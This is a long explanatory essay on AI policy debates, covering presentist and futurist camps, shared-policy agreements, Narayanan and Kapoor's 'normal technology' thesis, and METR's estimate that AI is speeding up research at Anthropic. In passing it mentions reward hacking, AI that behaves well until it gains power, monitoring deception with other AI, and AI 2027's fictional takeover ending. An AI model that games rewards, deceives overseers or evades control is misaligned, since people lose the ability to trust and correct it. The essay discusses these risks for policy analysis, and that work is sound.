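In 2018 Baum proposed that presentists and futurists stop arguing about which AI deserves attention and regroup into "societalists", who want AI to benefit society whichever systems worry them most, and "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake. Both old camps included some of each. Some futurists, for instance, wanted to build a generally intelligent machine mainly because it would be a great scientific achievement. Baum also rewrote Crawford's *New York Times* complaint about "hand-wringing"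 so that it criticised researchers who celebrate AI as an intellectual triumph and ignore its effects.

Baum thought societalists could cooperate on norms, technical research and policy. They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about society, starting with present problems because it is easier to persuade people to care about those. He expected researchers to still hold these norms when more advanced systems arrived. For technical research, his example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and several colleagues. One of the problems it covers is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Both a household robot and a superintelligence could do this.

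On policy, Baum expected work on present AI to teach lawyers and officials about the technology before they had to deal with more powerful versions. He also thought lawmakers could write rules general enough to survive technical change. He borrowed the example of a rule to "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", which is general enough, but it is hard to see how a court could enforce it. SB 1047's precise threshold for computing power would have been easier to enforce, but technical change could have made it outdated.

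Futurists may also gain more from Baum's bargain than presentists do. Baum hoped that some people who joined because of present problems would come to care about future generations. A presentist who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would gain allies, but would also help recruit for a cause they consider a distraction.

Researchers have not regrouped in this way. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compared AI safety, which includes most technical work on controlling advanced systems, with AI ethics, which concentrates on bias and other present harms. These fields only roughly match Baum's camps, and neither has much to do with defence or economic growth. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of the papers accounted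 for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the fields seem to share topics more readily than co-authors.

The gap is larger in what the papers discuss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate how seriously 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and checked 272 of the ratings themselves. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 59 papers combined the two fields' concerns while addressing their disagreements, and 32 simply attacked the other field's position. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

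The 95.4 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most technical papers have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field. The figure also suggests that few researchers are involved in the open quarrel. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two communities work together on shared problems, without insisting that they merge or adopt one philosophy. They think a forced merger could lose some useful diversity.

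### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

An incompletely theorised agreement is one in which people accept a policy without settling why it is right. Stix and Maas, who took the idea from constitutional law, write that such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They recommend this approach when a practical decision is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon, and they thought AI policy met both conditions.

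Stix and Maas give the publication of AI research as one example. Some people want researchers to be more careful about what they publish because criminals could misuse it. Others fear that open publication will eventually help someone build dangerous advanced AI. Both groups could support the same rules. Stix and Maas also suggest agreements on military AI, disinformation and technology that lets authorities shape what people believe. However, the anger at OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 suggests that a policy with two good reasons behind it may still be unpopular with the researchers who have to follow it.

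Stix and Maas also appeal to history. A public debate in 2003 between the nanotechnology researchers Drexler and Smalley left people with a caricature of the field as two hostile camps. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set common standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. These cases suggest that governments pay more attention to experts who agree. They are weaker evidence for policy agreements without shared reasons, because the opponents of missile defences seem to have shared a theory of nuclear deterrence as well as a policy.

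Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle. Nobody has worked out how far the agreement extends, so it may collapse when changes in AI raise a new question. An early agreement may also cut short a discussion that would have led both camps to a better policy. The worst result, in their view, is an agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the disagreement.

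### What Collins thought both camps could support

When Wiblin asked Collins in 2023 for policies that would appeal to several camps at once, the two of them came up with a fairly long list:

- Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Wiblin suggested it because it could prevent failures that harm users now and could also help with extinction risk. Collins agreed.
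- Better cybersecurity for frontier models would keep them from terrorists and rival states. This was also Wiblin's suggestion, and Collins thought he was "totally right".
- Public research money could pay for work on everything from present-day ethics to extinction risk. Collins thought companies would not fund enough of it. He suggested that a citizens' assembly might help decide how to divide the money.
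- Clearer benchmarks and standards would tell people who are not experts when they can rely on a system. Collins mentioned something like nutritional labels.
- Privacy-preserving machine learning would let developers train a model on mammograms, for example, without patients having to hand their records to a company. Governments might use similar methods to check the size of a training run without collecting other information.
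- Easier immigration for skilled workers would help the United States attract researchers. Collins strongly favoured it, but accepted that it might speed up AI development, which some people would count against it.

Collins thought that some of the conflicts were real. Someone very worried about extinction would prefer a few developers, working under tight security and closely with the government, while someone more worried about open science and competition would want small organisations to have access to the best models. Wiblin thought the right choice depended heavily on the size of the risk. It makes sense to favour openness if the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, but not if it is 1 in 2.

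Collins compared this to gun control. Hardly anyone wants hydrogen bombs sold to the public or kitchen knives banned, so the argument is about where to draw the line. But governments have plenty of data on gun deaths and none on extinction caused by AI. Wiblin recalled a project in which skilled forecasters and experts discussed the risk at length, and their estimates did not converge.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found fifteen themes in the papers that engaged with the other field. Openness versus security was the only theme that some kinds of paper discussed significantly more often than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it contains the central disagreement over centralised control of AI.

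Collins also understood why talk of extinction irritates people who work on present harms. At its worst, he said, it implies that nothing else matters because someone has run "some set of hypothetical numbers". He pointed out that many people have believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and that the world would probably be worse if everyone else had always let them do whatever they wanted.

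### Eleven points of agreement

The joint essay by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups is a harder test, because its authors had already disagreed in public and at length. Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after talking to both sides, and the others revised it until they thought it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025. The first five points are forecasts and the rest are mostly about policy:

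1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over one task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another.
2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. The *Normal Technology* side doubts that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would need to learn from the real world.
3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks. The two sides disagree about how well high scores predict performance in real jobs.
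4. AI may go on failing at ordinary tasks. None of the authors would be very surprised if it could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently early that year.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to behave as people want. Developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned and have other controls in place. The *AI 2027* side expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.
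7. Current AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
8. Developers of frontier models should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test the models during training as well as afterwards. Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need better protection.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow the industry, test models and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves.
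10. The diffusion of AI is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it against cyberattacks and other threats.
11. Very rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

AI systems have since proved several famous conjectures in mathematics, so the forecast about new discoveries already looks too cautious, at least in that field. The policy points are appealing largely because they depend less on the forecasts.

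The two groups still disagree strongly about the future. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", because the *AI 2027* side expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and eventually to overcome the limits that the other side relies on. The other side's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle ground" is hard to find. Their joint statement is therefore an incompletely theorised agreement.

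It is also vague in the way Stix and Maas warned about. It does not specify how much auditing is enough, who should pay for it, what should happen to a model that fails, or whether governments should slow AI development. Still, legislators have made the point about transparency more specific. According to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*, an Illinois law that partly mirrors those of California and New York will require large AI companies to establish safety standards and disclose more, starting in January 2027.

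### Shared policies and separate arguments

Someone can support everything on Collins's list and still keep the two conversations apart, because separation only limits which arguments can settle which questions. The Asterisk article reaches agreement on policies while keeping its forecasts for the years before strong AGI separate from those for the years after it.

Keeping the reasons distinct can also make a shared policy easier to revise. A company might protect a current model from theft because criminals could use it for hacking, and a far more powerful one because a thief could use it to cause a catastrophe. The risk of hacking might justify ordinary precautions, while the risk of catastrophe might justify guarding a data centre like a weapons laboratory. If lawmakers know which reason supports which precaution, they can change the expensive ones when forecasts change and keep the rest.

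The two sides disagree over evidence. Stix and Maas ask whether the failures of current systems are small demonstrations of what might go wrong with advanced AI, or whether that is an unwarranted extrapolation. Keeping the conversations strictly apart would mean ignoring these failures when thinking about transformative AI, which would discard some of the few observations available. Toner had moved closer to the critics on this by 2025.

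The critics also have a strong argument that policy advice should cover long-term consequences. If easier visas speed up AI research, advice on visa policy that omits this effect is incomplete. The chance that surveillance cameras help make a dictatorship permanent may be one of the best reasons to object to them. An adviser can list such effects separately and say how uncertain they are, but must then consider transformative AI as part of the job, which Toner in 2019 preferred to leave for weekends.

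## The case for making policy about present AI only

Some people would keep transformative AI out of policy advice, at least for now. They think that plans for superintelligence rest on guesswork and get in the way of solving present problems. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They later represented the sceptical side in the joint Asterisk essay.

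They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. They therefore expect transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition, but they disagree with the *AI 2027* group about how fast it will arrive, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

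### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps: inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use the products. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the last step in two, because people may start using a product long before their employers reorganise work around it.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software | What slows it down |
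|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | The principles of electromagnetism | Language models | The cost of computing; researchers' attachment to popular ideas |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Unreliability, and the cost of learning from real mistakes |
| Early adoption | Electric power in place of a factory's steam engine | People making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn and change their habits |
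| Adaptation | Factories laid out around the assembly line | Perhaps separate software for every person or team | Retraining, reorganisation and new laws |

A breakthrough in methods can happen suddenly, but it affects the economy only after the other three stages. Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades. In July 2026 he said it had not really started, even among software engineers.

Where mistakes have serious consequences, the need for safety limits how quickly AI can be developed and deployed. Epic's tool for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors' suspicions. Safety has also slowed the development of driverless cars. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours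 by playing against itself, but developers spent more than two decades improving cars through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because they could not let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads.

Organisations change slowly even when safety is not at stake. Factory owners who simply replaced steam with electricity gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and changed how they hired and trained workers. The benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

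Wiblin's objection to Toner, that software spreads much faster than wiring, applies here too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. Those figures describe older models and a public that had little experience with them. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that instant distribution has probably sped up diffusion slightly.

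Institutions impose further limits. Regulators forbid some uses of AI, privacy rules keep data from developers, and much of what a company knows is only in its employees' heads. Air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though keeping it is enormously costly.

### From slow effects to resilience

If the effects of AI take decades to unfold, governments have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to use that time to build resilience, which is society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI. A government might restrict access through export controls, licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

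The two approaches conflict. Collins said that people very worried about extinction would prefer only a few developers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people will do with AI, from terrorism to ordinary exploitation, and about a few companies gaining too much power. Having fewer developers would concentrate power further. It would also mean that a flaw in one model could expose everyone who relied on it, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Governments therefore cannot prepare for superintelligence just in case without making other risks worse. This is the strongest part of the argument, because it applies even if superintelligence is possible.

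Narayanan and Kapoor also do not think governments can set AI policy by comparing probabilities. Governments have no data on AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They likewise want governments to fund research and collect evidence before restricting anyone's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers can study an asteroid without bringing it closer, but nobody can observe a more advanced AI until someone has built it.

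The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sorts measures for resilience into four groups:

- Governments can protect the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- They can hire technical experts, pay for research on risks and require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent.
- They can build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI.
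- They can promote competition, including through open-weight models, and divide oversight among several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first three groups of policies to help whatever happens. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue those policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Most of their practical disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is about the fourth group.

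Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly confident that people can stay in control of AI. They accept that it will probably keep becoming more capable, but think people can decide how much power to give it. They expect organisations to test a system on smaller decisions before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would not be put in charge of a factory. This reasoning is less reassuring about a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. They consider such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it, but their argument about gradual trust assumes that these methods work.

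The essay also leaves out military AI, which the authors thought needed deeper analysis because of its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Their case is therefore much more complete for the economy than for national security, the other main near-term concern. The essay also does not argue against regulation in general. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, stresses that the argument does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

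### The authors' work in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor say that better models should not change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns what happens after developers build a model. This makes the thesis hard to test by watching models improve. Rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks would count against it, however, and they treat the rate of adoption as a key indicator.

In his Seoul talk, Narayanan added evidence about reliability. An agent that completes 70 percent of its tasks may succeed at the same ones every time, in which case an employer can assign it those, or it may fail unpredictably at any of them, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

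Narayanan also argued that people wrongly treat four achievements as one: recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors; humanlike AI; AI that transforms the economy; and superintelligence. He thought none of them implied any of the others. Existing models could transform the economy if people spent a couple of decades adapting to them. A far more intelligent system might still have to wait 10 to 15 years for clinical trials of a new drug.

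Narayanan was less persuasive about creativity. He said that language models seemed nowhere near the "Eureka moments" of science, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. AI has since proved conjectures, which makes those exceptions look more important. But mathematicians can check a proof, so this progress fits his prediction that AI would improve fastest at tasks with checkable results.

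Kapoor and Narayanan have also conceded that there is growing evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. Google announced in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) complained that Google had released neither the code nor the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but they still counted the experiment as part of that evidence.

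In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI has effects. But they also want evidence about the prospects of recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay barely discussed.

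### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, makes a political objection that does not depend on how fast AI spreads. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because AGI's promised benefits are so large and vague that they take priority over every other aim. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, people were not set up to coordinate a solution to climate change. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving it, so the country should build more data centres. Nobody can weigh that benefit against the data centres' emissions, because nobody has explained how AGI would produce it.

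AI Now also objects that such promises devalue expertise about particular places. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools. If AGI is about to overturn all work, their knowledge of particular hospitals and schools seems irrelevant, and the people who build or use AI become the experts on everything. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that some writers treat AGI as a magical solvent for human institutions.

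AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, as evidence that AGI may be far off. In the survey, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the advances of 2026 and covered only one route to AGI, but the objection to vague promises does not depend on it.

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, the Carnegie essay that criticised Britain's plans for its summit, O'Shaughnessy (2023) is more concerned with how governments work. Officials could in theory deal with both superintelligence and ordinary problems, but they have limited time, money and political capital. O'Shaughnessy wanted leaders to ask whether fear of superintelligence was diverting these resources from existing problems.

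He also worried that it would make risky proposals look reasonable. The Biden administration was trying to slow China's progress in AI without provoking a wider conflict, and believing that superintelligence was close could push it towards harsher restrictions on chips. Requiring companies to get a licence before training an advanced model might protect large firms from smaller competitors.

His last concern was about who takes part in decisions about AI. If governments treat AI as an urgent security problem, decisions move to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7 group of wealthy countries. Civil rights groups have less access to those meetings, and poorer countries may have none. Many of the people harmed by AI would then be left out of the debate about how those harms are distributed.

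Some of O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts are out of date. For example, he wrote that investment in self-driving vehicles had yet to pay off, which is no longer a good reason to expect little from AI. He acknowledged that evidence for superintelligence might emerge one day. His argument about priorities weakens as such evidence accumulates, but his questions about costs and participation remain good even if superintelligence is near.

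### Forecasts that gather money and allies

Sociologists who study expectations treat a forecast as both a belief and an action. A company that predicts AGI within a few years may attract investors, recruit engineers and persuade officials to approve new power plants. If enough people act on the prediction, they make it more likely to come true. A vague date is especially useful to the company because nobody can prove that it has passed.

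AI companies can gain from blurring the line between present and future AI. They can present current products to investors as the first signs of AGI, and they can encourage lawmakers to regulate future models instead of the ones on sale. There is some evidence of both beyond the motive. AI Now cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that treated AGI as AI able to create $100 billion in profits, which suggests that the term had a commercial use as well as a scientific one.

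The evidence on regulation is better. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI companies. According to O'Shaughnessy, these applied only to models more powerful than any then available, a limit OpenAI and others had lobbied for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that his proposed licences were "not for what these models are capable of today", and avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. Attention to future systems affected the scope of policy in this case, but that does not prove the White House would otherwise have obtained commitments on existing models.

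Other employers can also benefit. A company that cuts jobs because it is short of money may prefer to say AI has made the workers unnecessary. Narayanan said he and Kapoor examined such announcements about software engineers and found that the company was under financial pressure in every case.

People who warn of catastrophe gain attention, and perhaps funding, if a distant danger sounds close. AI Now argues that their warnings also help AI companies by making flawed products seem all-powerful and by strengthening the idea of a race with China. It points to increasingly aggressive export controls, but does not measure how much the warnings contributed to them or whether the warnings increased any company's sales.

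Critics of AI have incentives too. People who study present harms may find it easier to keep public attention and research money if everyone regards talk of the future as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book based on their essay, and their new organisation studies the bottlenecks that their theory predicts. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but a comforting or profitable forecast can still be correct, so these motives are a reason to check it more carefully rather than dismiss it unchecked.

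### A different answer from Toner's and Ball's

Toner in 2019 and Ball in 2025 kept transformative AI out of ordinary policy advice, but both saw some value in the subject. Ball wanted people to start imagining new institutions for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think such imagining has little value beyond a certain point. They write that at the start of the industrial revolution, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

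Governments would fund different work under separation than under a policy about present AI only. Under separation, some officials would plan for transformative AI while others worked on visas or hospital software. Those who want policy only about present AI would at most pay someone to watch for evidence that their assumptions had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to separation than AI Now is, because the new laboratory is interested in recursive self-improvement, while AI Now wants people to ask whose interests the whole subject serves.

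People who hold either position can prefer resilience. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that advanced models could help someone kill thousands or even millions of people. She still thinks strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and damage freedom, and she prefers an approach based on resilience.

### Fast laboratories and fast attackers

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow change in most of the economy does not imply slow change everywhere. An AI company can use a new model the day training finishes. In the February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball argued that automated research might speed up AI dramatically without most of the public or most policymakers noticing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers already release eight times as much code per quarter as they did from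 2021 to 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, so faster research matters less than it seems. They also doubt that AI can yet replace researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. But two papers are a small sample, and good engineering alone may speed up research that people direct.

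AI laboratories also deploy AI themselves. A model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments could do serious damage there before any hospital had bought it. AI as Normal Technology relies on outside limits, such as regulators and cautious customers, which would not necessarily prevent this. It acknowledged part of the problem in 2025, conceding that its thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. Narayanan's 2026 talk defended the thesis only "unless and until" there is such a break with the past.

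Software attacks are a harder case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about danger. He thought AI was abnormal because its new abilities surprise even its developers, and that this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing certain products.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They agreed that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on a separate claim, that society can help defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. Programs that find flaws in software have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders made these programs standard tools, partly because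 defenders have better access to the systems they test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

They also doubt that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities for long. They estimated that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, and AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors track. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control which models anyone could release, and tighten those controls as training became cheaper. They mention the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, which might have held back online banking and shopping had they lasted.

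However, their own theory poses a problem for this answer, because if organisations take years to adopt new technology, they may also take years to adopt new defences. A hospital has to find the money, test the software and train its staff, while an attacker needs only one working method. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk. They concede that the US government is poor at the patient, coordinated work resilience requires, and that it had taken no concrete federal action even on the measures both sides support.

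A test of this kind may already have begun. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* on 3 December that three US government bodies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in breaking codes and attacking computers. The government and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The new codes can protect a hospital's records only after the hospital and its suppliers have installed them.

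## The case for building today's policy around transformative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for resilience gives hospitals, schools and government agencies years to adapt. Some people doubt there will be that much time. They want governments to build today's policy around transformative AI and to judge decisions about chips, company security or visas mainly by how well they prepare for it.

The case for building today's policy around transformative AI depends on AI speeding up AI research. Better models help researchers build the next models sooner, and those help them even more. Radically transformative AI could then arrive only a year or two after systems that are merely useful to programmers, which would leave governments very little time to respond.

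Supporters of this approach also argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. A government that prepares too early wastes money and perhaps some growth, but it can change course. If it prepares too late, people may already have lost control of AI, or one country may have gained a permanent lead. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that early restrictions can also be hard to reverse, because they may leave a few companies in control of the technology. The argument is therefore stronger for measures that don't concentrate power, such as guarding models from theft, than for limits on who may build them.

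### From *Situational Awareness* to *AI 2027*

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback between better machines and faster research, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a much wider audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, released four years later, to a good high-school student. He attributed this progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and changes that let people get more out of a model, such as giving it tools. He thought that if these trends continued, models might plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run enormous numbers of copies, which might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

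*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, turned the same mechanism into a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, AI helps the company improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would have without AI in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and about 50 times as fast by that September. OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of 2027.

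*AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* point to very different policies. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He urged American laboratories to tighten their security at once and expected the government to take charge of developing advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain continues with a system it cannot trust because it is competing with China, and in one of the story's two endings AI kills almost everyone. A government that accepted the mechanism both works describe would still have to decide whether to race or slow down.

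*AI 2027* somewhat overestimated the early pace of AI progress. For mid-2025 it forecast a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best models that summer scored about 75 percent. In early 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, although most of the less quantitative predictions had held up. The project had already pushed its forecast for fully automated coding several years later. In November 2026, however, new evidence about research speed pointed toward faster progress.

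### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That evidence came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. From August to October, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei's September appeal for a slowdown came in the middle of METR's visit.

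The public estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

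METR guessed that AI's help caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. The speed-up might not happen again if a new type of model caused much of it. However, Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in research over the next year.

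Earlier evidence had been much weaker. In April Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence of acceleration from Anthropic's Mythos model "extremely limited". In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration in the autumn either. Their expectations are therefore unlikely to explain what they found.

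The main weakness of the assessment is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. In their joint essay in Asterisk, both groups of forecasters wanted governments to watch for secret, rapid improvement, but here a nonprofit did so at Anthropic's invitation.

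Without the company's data, outsiders might have missed the change. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace has stayed the same. That argument is much harder to make once unreleased models are included. A government that relied on public products to decide when to act would be slow to notice such a change.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold one

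Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If each contributed half of past growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before for the total rate to double. Since some of the acceleration may have other causes, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

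Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so that progress in software rises with the square root of each:

software progress = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments follows its previous trend, research labour must increase fourfold to double the pace of progress and ninefold to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that after several months at the new pace, AI would have to make researchers work about ten times as fast to maintain it.

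Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), made a more cautious estimate, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code. Kwa calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

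People can easily confuse these figures, because all of them describe how much AI has "sped up" research at one company:

| What has become faster | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall improvement of models on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (METR) |
| Improvement of software alone | 2 to 3 times (Cotra) |
| Researchers' work | More than 2 times (Kwa); about 10 times (Cotra); about 12 times (staff reports) |
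| Code production | 8 times (Anthropic) |

*AI 2027* counted improvements in algorithms, so its numbers are best compared with Cotra's figure of a two- to threefold speed-up. The scenario reached a threefold speed-up in January 2027. By this measure, progress in October 2026 was on schedule or a little ahead, and Mowshowitz puts it several months ahead. The comparison is rough, though, and nobody has yet seen anything like the fiftyfold speed-up that the scenario's ending depends on.

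Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It will compound only if the extra research each advance allows AI to do outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next advance. Cotra's model accounts for this difficulty, since a constant tenfold speed-up would not be enough to maintain the new pace as ideas became harder to find. METR studied possible bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, so the public cannot see the evidence on the question that matters most to the forecast.

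### Anthropic's threshold

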